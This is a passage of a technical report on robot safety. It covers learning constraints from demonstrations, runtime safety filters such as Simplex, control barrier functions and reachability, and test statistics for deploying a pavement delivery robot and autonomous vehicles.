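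*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports learning constraints on a simulated four-legged robot, then reusing them on a simple point-shaped robot and on a four-legged one with two legs disabled. Both performed at expert level. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated these transfer tests with slightly better results. In both studies, each new robot learned its own way of moving under the reused constraint. The experiments therefore support reusing a constraint in planning, but not copying a braking trigger from one machine to another.

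Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to recover the original rule. The first is to learn from machines that move differently and forbid only the states that every machine's constraint forbids. With the two delivery robots, this would give a minimum distance of 2.125 m at full speed, and adding a machine with better brakes would bring it closer to 1.0 m. The second is to learn from features that don't depend on how the machine moves. A robot that stops 1.0 m from someone has been at every distance down to 1.0 m, so a program given only distance would learn the 1.0 m rule. Each robot could then add its own stopping distance, but the designers would have to know in advance that distance is the right feature.

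### Several constraints can fit the same recordings

A constraint is identifiable if enough demonstrations would single it out from all the alternatives. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, show how this can fail even in a tiny world. Theirs is a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden area, where the demonstrators take the shortest permitted route. Each square could be safe or forbidden, so there are about 33.6 million possible maps. The demonstrations rule out most of them:

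| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that permit the demonstrated routes | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps that also explain why the demonstrators took no shorter route | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ on two squares. No journey on this grid has a shorter route that passes through only one of them, so no number of further demonstrations could show which map is correct.

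Chou and colleagues also prove that safe demonstrations can establish only the outer shell of a forbidden region, as thick as the distance the machine can travel in one time step. For a robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and records its position ten times a second, the shell is 15 cm thick. The recordings could be used to prove that 0.9 m from a pedestrian is too close, but not that 0.5 m is. Anyone would correctly infer that 0.5 m is also too close, but the inference is harder for a stretch of pavement that people walk round, because they may be avoiding the whole area or just a puddle at its edge.

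States missing from the expert's recorded behavior are a wider problem, and methods treat them in opposite ways. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that algorithms generally look for the smallest set of bans that accounts for the recordings, so a state stays permitted unless there is evidence against it. The theorem's ideal classifier forbids every state that the learner visits and the expert does not. A delivery robot could therefore treat an unrecorded alley as open or closed, depending on the method its engineers chose.

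Constraint learning can also treat a preference as a prohibition. People may walk round a bus queue only to look in a shop window, for example. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used learned constraints to label states as safe or unsafe, then trained a program to correct dangerous commands. They warn that the program will forbid safe states if the expert avoids them for reasons missing from the assumed goal. In their simplest test, with one round obstacle, it also forbade open ground far from the obstacle because no demonstrations went there. The robot never hit the obstacle and reached its goal in 80.6% of trials, compared with 86.2% when the researchers supplied the true labels.

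In the same study, a simulated drone that had to stay off the ground crashed in 17.1% of trials with learned labels and 1.5% with true ones. Crashes fell to 9.3% without a shortcut that sped up training, so the shortcut caused part of the difference. Imperfect learning can therefore leave real dangers out of the constraint as well as add imaginary ones.

Learning the goal along with the constraint does not remove the ambiguity, because many combinations of goals and constraints can produce the same behaviour, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also proves that a demonstrator's goal becomes harder to identify when safety constraints restrict what they do. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023)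 proposes splitting the explanation of the behaviour into a task-specific part and a remainder, which serves as the constraint. However, a preference that holds across tasks, such as walking on the shady side of the street, would probably end up in the remainder too.

### What more tasks, known goals and confidence levels add

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of learning constraints from several tasks in a simulated maze, where a robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty. From one task, the program learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate map from each task and averaging the ten maps also failed, but learning one map from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

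Kim and colleagues prove that recovering the constraint exactly takes as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 200 for a 25-square grid with eight possible moves. Each policy must be the best possible for its task, and the constraint must limit what it does. They regard exact recovery as unrealistic and offer a weaker guarantee. If the recorded tasks are a large enough random sample of the tasks the robot will face, and the true constraint is among the candidates, then the robot will be nearly as safe as the expert on average across tasks. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. A company that trained its robots in one district and sent them to another would break the sampling condition. Even where the condition holds, a robot could behave poorly outside schools and still have a good average if few deliveries pass one.

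When the demonstrators' goals are known, Chou and colleagues' program can also guarantee that certain squares are forbidden. It checks which squares are forbidden on every map that fits the recordings. The guarantee holds if the program also has a model of how the machine moves and the forbidden areas are too thick for the machine to jump across in one step. The list of these squares may be far from complete, so a robot that avoids only those squares could still break the constraint.

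Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, certify safe behaviour without knowing the demonstrators' goals. Their method uses the fact that if two policies keep their average costs within certain limits, so does any mixture of the two. Suppose one operator averages 4 steps per trip close to pedestrians and none in the road, while another averages none close to pedestrians and 6 in the road. A robot that copies each of them half the time averages 2 and 3, which must be within the limits if both operators were, but a robot that averages 4 and 6 might exceed them.

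Lindner and colleagues prove that these mixtures are the largest set of policies anyone can guarantee safe without further assumptions. The guarantee requires that every demonstrator was safe, that the costs are weighted sums of known features, and that the robot works in the same environment as the demonstrators. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot can only replay old behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues in effect answer this with a proof that the loss disappears as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the demonstrators are close to optimal and future goals resemble past ones. It is not known how many demonstrations a busy street would need.

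*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that addresses the shortage of data by letting the engineer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that has at least that probability of being no less strict than the true one. It estimates the fraction of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe, along with the uncertainty in that estimate, and uses a cautious figure from the low end of the range.

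For example, suppose the program starts with a uniform prior over the share of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. If 4 recordings count fully in favour of the manoeuvre, we can be 90% confident that this share is at least 0.1^(1/5), or 63%. With 49 such recordings, the lower bound rises to 0.1^(1/50), or about 95%. More data therefore loosens the constraint without lowering the confidence. If the constraint is still too strict for the robot to do its job, the engineer can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

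Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks based on recordings of human drivers. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every simulated robot except one that had to balance a pole. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

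This confidence applies only to the amount of data. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is known and the demonstrators make no mistakes, and that it cannot guarantee zero violations. A 10% chance that the constraint is too loose also differs from a 10% chance of error on each trip. A company's thousand robots would all share the same constraint, so if it is too loose, every one could come too close to people day after day.

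### What people do and what they ought to do

Even a perfect method would recover only the limits that its demonstrators obeyed. Suppose a street has a 20 mph limit, most drivers do about 25 mph and one does 31 mph. Scobee and Sastry's method, which treats a banned action as impossible, would have to set any limit at 31 mph or higher. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* similarly predicts that its own method would probably learn constraints that make flawed demonstrations look optimal.

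An engineer can discard the speeding drivers' demonstrations, much as Britain's draft principles specify law-abiding drivers for comparisons. But this requires a written speed limit, which the engineer could put directly into the software. Learning is most useful where no written rule exists, but then the engineer has no such standard for deciding whose demonstrations to discard.

Regional habits raise a similar problem. Suppose people in one city routinely pass each other at half a metre, and people in another leave a full metre. If engineers pool recordings from both cities and learn a single hard constraint, it will permit half a metre in both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts mixed recordings into groups and learns a constraint for each. This could reveal the difference between the cities, but not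 the reason for it. The closer distance could be a local custom that the robot should follow, or people may dislike it but accept it because the pavements are narrow.

Recordings can also leave out the people a constraint most needs to protect. If 1 trip in 100 includes an encounter with a wheelchair user, an engineer who records 50 trips has about a 60% chance of recording no such encounter. In those recordings, people with trolleys may often wait on kerb ramps because nobody needs the ramp. They would move for a wheelchair user, but the recordings don't show this, so the program learns that waiting on a ramp is acceptable. A confidence-aware method would not necessarily help, because more recordings of the same kind would make it more confident that the behaviour is acceptable.

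There is still a good case for learning unwritten norms from behaviour. In an example from Kim and colleagues, you ask a friend to make toast in your kitchen and don't think to add that they shouldn't break the plates. Behaviour can also provide a numerical measure of a vague value such as consideration. And a person who takes a longer route to give others room accepts a small inconvenience, which may be better evidence of what they value than a survey answer.

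The case against learning constraints from people's behaviour is that behaviour also reflects haste, habit and unequal power. Pedestrians step aside for a loaded trolley partly because it would hurt if it hit them. A robot that learned from the person pushing the trolley could learn to expect pedestrians to get out of the way. The pedestrians appear in the recordings, but only the person pushing the trolley serves as a demonstrator. People may also want more space from a machine than from another person, and recordings of people passing each other can't show this.

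These objections are mainly to treating behaviour as an authority, so it can still be a useful source of ideas. Engineers can learn from recordings that people leave more room beside toddlers, and roughly how much. They can then ask parents, wheelchair users and other people on the street whether a robot should leave the same distance. This works only if the engineers can express the learned constraint in terms those people can understand and dispute.

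The checks below would expose the main ways a learned constraint can fail, and their results could later serve as evidence in a safety case.

| Failure | Example for the delivery robot | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint includes another machine's stopping distance | A heavier robot starts braking at 2.125 m and hits someone | Measure the new robot's braking and recalculate its last safe distance at each speed |
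| Several constraints fit the recordings | Three maps disagree about two squares | Search for other constraints that fit equally well, and inspect where they differ |
| A preference passes for a prohibition | The robot refuses to use the sunny side of the street | Record people on other errands and in other weather, and ask them why they chose their route |
| Nobody visited the state | The robot treats an unrecorded alley as open | Map how many recordings cover each place and speed, and mark the gaps as unknown |
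| There are too few demonstrations | The learned clearance changes from week to week | Relearn the constraint from different subsets of the recordings and compare the results |
| The demonstrators broke the norm | A road vehicle learns a 31 mph limit on a 20 mph street | Compare the constraint with written law, and have people review the most extreme recordings |
| The recordings mix different habits | The robot passes at half a metre in a city where people leave a metre | Learn a constraint for each place or group and compare them |
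| Some people are missing from the recordings | The robot waits on a kerb ramp | Count encounters by type of road user, and run supervised trials with the groups that are missing |

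## Enforcing constraints while the machine runs

Nobody can test a learned controller in every situation it will meet on a street. Engineers therefore add software that checks the controller's commands while the robot is moving and corrects the dangerous ones, a practice called runtime assurance. The software can enforce a clearance written by a person or learned from demonstrations, but the guarantee differs.

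### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to try out new controllers on critical systems without risking an accident. Its high-performance controller, which today is often a learned one, comes with no guarantee of safety. Its safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do nothing but brake. A monitor switches control between the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the monitor's switching rule separately for each use.

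Suppose the delivery robot runs ten control cycles a second and is travelling at 1.5 m/s. One cycle could go like this:

1. The perception software reports a pedestrian standing 2.6 m ahead.
2. The learned controller proposes to carry straight on at full speed.
3. The monitor calculates that after one more cycle the robot would be 2.45 m from the pedestrian. The safe controller needs 2.5 m to stop with a metre to spare, including its half-second reaction time, so the next cycle would be too late.
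4. The monitor hands control to the safe controller, which brakes.
5. In later cycles the monitor repeats the check, and if the pedestrian steps aside, the learned controller takes over again.

The monitor only has to keep the robot in states from which the safe controller can recover it. This requires no analysis of the learned controller, which can therefore be as complicated as its designers like.

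The safety argument therefore depends on the monitor and the safe backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a disagreement about how much engineers must verify in advance. Some want heavy verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller, while others assume nothing about the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace prior verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

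Switching is a drastic remedy because it takes all control away from the learned controller after one bad command. Zheng and colleagues point out that the software can instead reject or modify that command and leave the learned controller in charge.

### Three ways to correct an action

A shield enforces a temporal logic rule, such as a requirement that the robot leave a kerb ramp within 5 seconds. Before the robot goes into service, a program combines the rule with a simplified model of the street and treats the result as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The program works backwards from violations to mark every state from which the surroundings could force the robot to break the rule. On the street, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

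If driving off the ramp takes 2 seconds and, in the model, a passer-by can block the way for up to 2 seconds, the shield makes the robot start leaving after 1 second. If the passer-by can stand there indefinitely, the shield keeps the robot off ramps, so it can never cross the road. The model also has to stay small, because ten pedestrians with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ possible arrangements.

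A control barrier function works directly with continuous quantities such as distance. It is a function h that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For the clearance rule, h = d − 1.0, the same margin that robustness measures. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where x is the state, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The robot may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and once there it may go no further. When the learned controller's command fails this test, the filter finds the closest command that passes.

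With α = 1 per second, a robot driving straight at a standing person may travel at 1.5 m/s when it is 2.5 m away, 1.0 m/s at 2.0 m and 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m. In this simple form, the proof assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. That assumption is safe with α = 1 because the filter never requires braking harder than 1.5 m/s², which the robot can achieve. With α = 3, the robot would keep full speed until 1.5 m and then need to brake three times as hard as it can. It would stop 0.75 m from the person, closer than the proof allows.

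A reachability filter calculates how late the machine can leave its correction. It gives each state s a value:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the present margin and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts from now on to keep that minimum as large as possible. The states where V is negative make up the backward reachable tube. For the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, V reaches zero 1.75 m from a standing person, ignoring reaction time. The filter leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged until that point, then replaces them with the action that leads to the highest V. It intervenes much later than the barrier function with α = 1, but the sudden braking might alarm a pedestrian.

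| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Computation | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The robot never breaks the rule in any sequence of events the model allows | The model covers what people might do, and perception recognises the events in the rule | Heavy in advance, then a quick lookup | Blocks risky actions even when trouble is unlikely |
| Control barrier function | A robot that starts in the safe set stays there | The motion model and measured distances are right, and a permitted command always exists | A small optimisation problem in each cycle | Slows the robot early and can leave it stuck |
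| Reachability filter | A robot that starts outside the tube never violates the constraint | The motion model and measured state are right, and disturbances stay within set limits | At 100 grid points per dimension, a million states for three dimensions and a trillion for six | Interferes least, but corrects sharply at the last moment |

Engineers often train a neural network to approximate V when the grid would be too large. The filter may still work well, but the guarantee in the table no longer applies.

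### When the constraint is learned

All three methods take the constraint as given. If the constraint is a written rule to stay 1.0 m away, a correct filter guarantees that the robot does so. If the constraint was learned, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays inside the set that a program learned to treat as safe. If the program learned a clearance of 0.8 m by mistake, the filter will enforce 0.8 m and log no violations. The learned set may also include another machine's stopping distance, as Qadri and colleagues proved, so a new robot may need a recalculated filter.

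An experiment with a robot arm shows how a low violation count can hide such errors. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o listed common-sense dangers, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. Barrier functions then enforced the list at 45 cycles a second while a person steered the arm. In one scene with a cup of water and some books, the arm broke a constraint 70% of the time without a filter, and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions and similar geometric faults. With the full filter, it broke none in 40 recorded movements.

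That zero covers both the language model's common-sense constraints and the geometric ones, which came from camera measurements of the scene and from the arm's shape and limits. It shows that the arm obeyed the constraints it was given, but not that the language model had chosen the right ones. On a separate benchmark of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct, and the rest were unnecessary. A filter that enforced every constraint it was given would score perfectly even if some were unnecessary or the model had left out a real danger.

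### Filters with social and semantic content

Some constraints depend on what things are as well as where they are. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this semantic safety and argues that nobody can list all the constraints it involves. Harm may also come long after a constraint is violated.

To enforce a rule against carrying hot coffee over a person, engineers could adapt the method Brunke and colleagues used for the laptop. Their software takes the points that depth cameras measured on the laptop, copies them upwards beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around the resulting column. A barrier function then keeps the cup out of that shape. The laptop stayed still, but a person may lean forward under the cup, and Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

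An ordinary camera also cannot show whether the coffee is hot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls this an estimation gap, meaning that the sensors cannot show whether the machine is violating the constraint now. Engineers could add a heat sensor or treat every cup as hot. In a prediction gap, the sensors can detect a failure once it happens but give no reliable warning beforehand.

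#### Different treatment for people and objects

Ordinary safety filters treat a person the same way as a chair of the same size. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) gave a four-legged robot a barrier function that pushes it away from people more strongly than from walls, and added a preferred side for passing. In one test, a person cornered the robot in a dead end. The robot settled about 32 cm further from the person than the centre of the remaining space, whereas it settled almost exactly in the centre when the filter treated people and walls equally. The onboard computer took 50 to 70 milliseconds to update the map and barrier, and a faster filter corrected the robot's movements between updates.

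The strength of each push is a value judgement, and Yang and colleagues set it by hand. Their proof covers a robot with a fixed heading that responds instantly to speed commands. They acknowledge that errors in recognising and locating people set the practical limit on safety.

Caregiving robots must work even closer to people. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong et al., 2026) separates hard constraints, which the robot must never break, from soft ones, which it satisfies when it can. For example, the robot must stay at least 10 cm from any person while cutting food. When feeding someone who is watching television, it tries not to block their view, but may do so if safety requires it. Engineers define the hard constraints in advance, and a language model suggests the soft ones. This limits the damage a bad suggestion can do, but a danger the engineers did not foresee would probably be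 covered only by a soft constraint.

#### Rules from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, can propose a rule while the machine runs. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), such a model processes images from a mobile robot's camera and might infer from a wet-floor sign that the area around it is dangerous. Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out. The system prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about context.

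The models are too slow to check every movement, so they usually adjust a faster filter. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a model rates how much caution a scene needs, and the software lowers α accordingly. A wheeled robot became more cautious as it approached a person, went round them and carried on. As scenes grew more complex, lightweight models' ratings distinguished less well between them. *From Words to Safety* (2025) instead starts with an instruction, such as telling a hospital robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, and uses predefined templates to convert it into constraints.

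#### Filters in a learned latent space

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, are easy to recognise but hard to describe geometrically. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how that state will change. They trained a second network to recognise spills, and approximated V within the world model's predictions.

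The filter reduced the share of lifts that spilled sweets from 73.4% to 26.4% on a robot arm whose controller had learned a bad way of lifting an open bag of Skittles. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The filter also handled Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer M&M's bags. Its training data included 150 recordings of spills, because a world model can only flag failures that it can predict. Recording spills of hot coffee on people would be unsafe, so the equivalent filter for coffee would need dummies or simulation.

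Unfamiliar situations can also make the predictions absurd. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model predicts that a robot will enter a dangerous area and then jump instantly to a safe place, so the filter would classify the dangerous action as safe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore offer no formal assurance for their system.

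Most latent filters enforce only the constraint they were trained on. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new one with an image, and Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task of moving a block, their filter cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful deliveries fell from 100% to 40%. A version given the objects' true positions still had collisions in 46% of runs, and successful deliveries rose only to 60%, so poor vision explains only part of the filter's failures.

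*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses boundaries of 1 m around obstacles for a walking humanoid robot, the same clearance as in this report's example. It compares camera, lidar (laser ranging) and combined versions of the filter. It also reports tests of the camera version on the physical robot, before and after further training.

### Missed detections and false alarms

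A filter cannot protect a pedestrian whom the robot fails to detect. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on still images, and the best recognised only 56.4% of the scenes in which a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. Several models classified nearly every scene as safe.

A hazard that is hard to see now will probably still be hard to see a tenth of a second later, which limits how much repeated looks help. If a detector misses a hazard 10% of the time, the probability of five misses in a row could be close to 10%, rather than the 1 in 100,000 it would be if each look were independent. Ravichandran and colleagues reserve part of their permitted risk for scenes that the model cannot interpret, and use cautious detection rates for the rest. Their guarantee also holds only if the robot detects a dangerous area before entering it.

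Another remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler obstacle detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a lidar method that provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With k = 0.05 and b = 0.1 m, for example, it would detect anything at least 30 cm tall at 4 m, but might miss a small dog. The formula also gives a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian walking towards the vehicle.

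Too many false alarms from a monitor can keep a machine from doing its job. A monitor that runs ten cycles a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 cycles would stop the delivery robot about every 17 minutes. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, a vehicle with an older monitor design braked for obstacles in the next lane and completed only 10% of its journeys. When the monitor also used the learned system's lane detection, the vehicle completed 70%. It hit nothing with either design.

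Using learned information in the monitor can make it less independent. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor keeps its original guarantee if this information neither feeds into the obstacle detection that the monitor checks nor depends on it. Lane detection met this condition in their system. Image processing that runs before obstacle detection would not, because a single fault there could cause both the learned controller and the monitor to miss an obstacle.

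### When there is no safe fallback

Simplex proofs assume that the safe controller always has a safe action available. For the barrier function with α = 1, a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s limits the robot's speed to (d − 2.4) m/s. The robot must stop by the time they are 2.4 m apart, and then back away. If someone is standing behind it, no command satisfies the inequality.

Ravichandran and colleagues avoid this difficulty mathematically because their robot can always stand still, which satisfies their barrier condition. But standing still can itself be a failure, as it was for the robot on the Forbes Avenue ramp. A robotaxi could fail in a similar way if a false alarm stopped it in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it, delaying the patient even though the car kept its distance from everyone.

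One remedy is to ask for a better plan before braking. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor sends the violated constraint to the learned controller, which proposes a new plan. The safe controller brakes only if that plan also fails the check.

Engineers can also provide several fallbacks, such as pulling over, creeping forward and stopping, and rank them for each kind of place. But each fallback needs its own verification, and a car that makes way for an ambulance has to recognise the ambulance. The safe controller starts to lose the simplicity that made it verifiable. A siren detector with its own microphone might be a reasonable addition, since it could work independently of the car's obstacle detection.

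The more thorough solution is to treat a harmful stop as a failure. If the failure set includes stopping on a kerb ramp or blocking a narrow street, a reachability filter will keep the robot from entering either place unless it is guaranteed to be able to leave. This makes the robot slower and sometimes prevents it from reaching a customer. Someone must also have foreseen that the robot could block a ramp or an ambulance.

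### What ASTM F3269 asks of aircraft

The fallback problem is harder for aircraft because a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air. The standards body ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for drones with software too complex to verify by the usual methods. A 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft systems.

The standard calls such software a complex function and surrounds it with a version of Simplex. When a safety monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a set boundary, a switch passes control to a recovery function, which might climb, circle or open a parachute. A person can also take the place of the complex function or the recovery function, so the system could protect an aircraft from its pilot's mistakes or hand control to a pilot.

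F3269 requires designers to determine the safe boundaries and establish which hazards the arrangement covers. They must also develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions with rigour that depends on a safety assessment. A recovery function that prevents a crash into a crowd would need stronger evidence than one that prevents the loss of an empty drone over the sea.

The standard leaves it to the designers and the aviation authority to set the boundaries. A company could use this arrangement to stop its drones from hovering outside bedroom windows, but someone would first have to make that a requirement and specify a minimum distance.

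## Testing and field evidence that a machine keeps to its constraints

A runtime filter's guarantee depends on a motion model, a set of sensors and a list of constraints, any of which can be wrong on a real street. So before a council allows the delivery robot onto its pavements, it will want evidence of how the whole machine behaves. Engineers can get some of that evidence by querying the robot's software and some from simulated or staged encounters, but they can get the rest only by operating the robot on real streets.

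### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied whether a small set of questions could separate aligned robots from misaligned ones, much as a short examination qualifies people to drive without years of observation.

Their definition compares the robot with the best possible behaviour by the human's standards. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state s, using the human's reward function, and let V(s) be what the robot's policy can expect. The policy is ε-aligned if

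V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if ε = 0. Because this treats values as rewards, it allows trade-offs. If coming too close to someone costs 100 points and ε is 1, a robot with a 1% chance of doing so on each trip can still count as aligned.

A few questions can be enough if two assumptions hold. The first is that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot share, such as seconds of travel and seconds spent within 1.0 m of a pedestrian. The second is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best by its own weights. Every choice on which the human has a clear view then puts a limit on those weights:

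w · (Φₐ − Φᵦ) > 0.

Here w is the list of the robot's weights, Φₐ is the list of feature totals that follow from an action the human would choose, and Φᵦ is the list of totals that follow from one the human would reject. A robot whose weights satisfy all of these inequalities is aligned in every state. Most of the inequalities are redundant.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can take detours to avoid passing people too closely, and the human would accept a delay of up to 10 seconds to avoid one second of closeness. On the robot's route, each detour adds either 4 seconds or less for every second of closeness it avoids, or 20 seconds or more. Two questions are enough to test the robot. Would it take a detour that adds 4 seconds per second of closeness avoided, and would it refuse one that adds 20? If both answers are yes, the longest delay it will accept is between 4 and 20 seconds,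 so it will agree with the human about every detour on the route. Two questions were also enough to verify any rational robot in one of Brown and colleagues' simulated worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water.

Brown and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the tester can read the robot's weights, sample its rewards or values, or ask which of two paths it prefers. Watching what the robot does is not enough for an exact test, because a robot that acts well in some state today might act differently there tomorrow. For cases where the tester can only watch, they offer approximate tests, which pick informative states and check whether the robot's action in each is one the human would accept. One version picks states where a bad choice would have serious consequences, but many of the states it picked tested the same thing. Another, adapted from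 a method for teaching robots a reward with as few examples as possible, was nearly perfect in small grid worlds.

Few people could write down their own reward function. In a driving simulation, a program instead learned a tester's values from their comparisons between pairs of paths, then used those values to create an exam for robots. With simulated testers, the best exams classified every robot correctly, and one had only six questions. In a small pilot study with comparisons from real people, accuracy fell to 72%.

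The rationality assumption is the main difficulty for a machine on the street. A learned controller may have no reward weights, and it can behave well at two detours and badly at a third, so an exam covering the first two would be evidence only about those two. The shared features are also a problem, because a robot with no concept of a kerb ramp can answer every question about distance correctly and still block a ramp. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can come from a neural network, and that robots can learn to notice when their features fail to explain what a person wants. That would help only after somebody had complained about the blocked ramp. For now, the method is more useful for choosing informative test cases than for certifying a robot.

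### How many clean encounters are enough

Without such assumptions, testers have to count. If a robot has a probability p of breaking its clearance rule in each encounter, the probability of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

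| Encounters without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

One violation raises the last requirement from 300,000 encounters to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. Vin and colleagues' verification tool uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows for any number of failures. The tool also fixes the number of tests in advance. A tester who checks the figure as results come in and stops once it looks good will overstate the confidence.

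If 100 robots each pass 200 pedestrians a day, the fleet will reach 300,000 encounters in 15 days. But if only 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, about 300 of those encounters will be with wheelchair users. No failures in those 300 would show only that the robots fail in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters with wheelchair users, compared with 1 in 100,000 for pedestrians in general. Showing the same limit for wheelchair users would take the fleet 41 years.

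Checking several groups requires more encounters with each one. If a company calculates a separate 95% bound for each of ten groups, there can be a 40% chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, it needs about 530,000 clean encounters with each group.

Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of that system as a whole, so testing must start again after each software update. A company that updates its robots every month could repeat the general pedestrian test each time, but it would never finish the test for wheelchair users before the next update.

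The formula also assumes that encounters are independent and that future encounters will be similar. Robots that repeatedly pass the same commuters on the same dozen streets provide less evidence than the same number of independent encounters would, and a summer without violations is weak evidence of how they will behave on icy pavements.

### Scenario tests and simulated traffic

Most encounters are easy, so testers can learn more from each test by concentrating on hard ones. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, sets out a framework for doing this with automated road vehicles. It organises scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, surrounding traffic or control of the vehicle.

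*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan team's method for outside testers, who may have no access to a car's software. The method has two tests, one of individual driving skills and one of whole journeys in simulated traffic.

The skills test resembles a human driving examination. One skill is responding to a car that cuts in. The team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic, then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake for each combination of distance and relative speed. It left out cases that need almost no braking and cases where a crash is unavoidable, and sampled the difficult cases most densely. This produced 36 cases, which the team ran three times each. The car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

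A finite set of cases can support a claim about the whole range only under the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The method assumes that a pass in a harder case supports conclusions about a narrower range of similar cases, and calculates from this how many cases are needed for 95% confidence.

The results, published in October 2026, are in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that they expect may perform less well than commercial ones. In simulation it passed 6 of 14 skills. These are five of the results:

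| Skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
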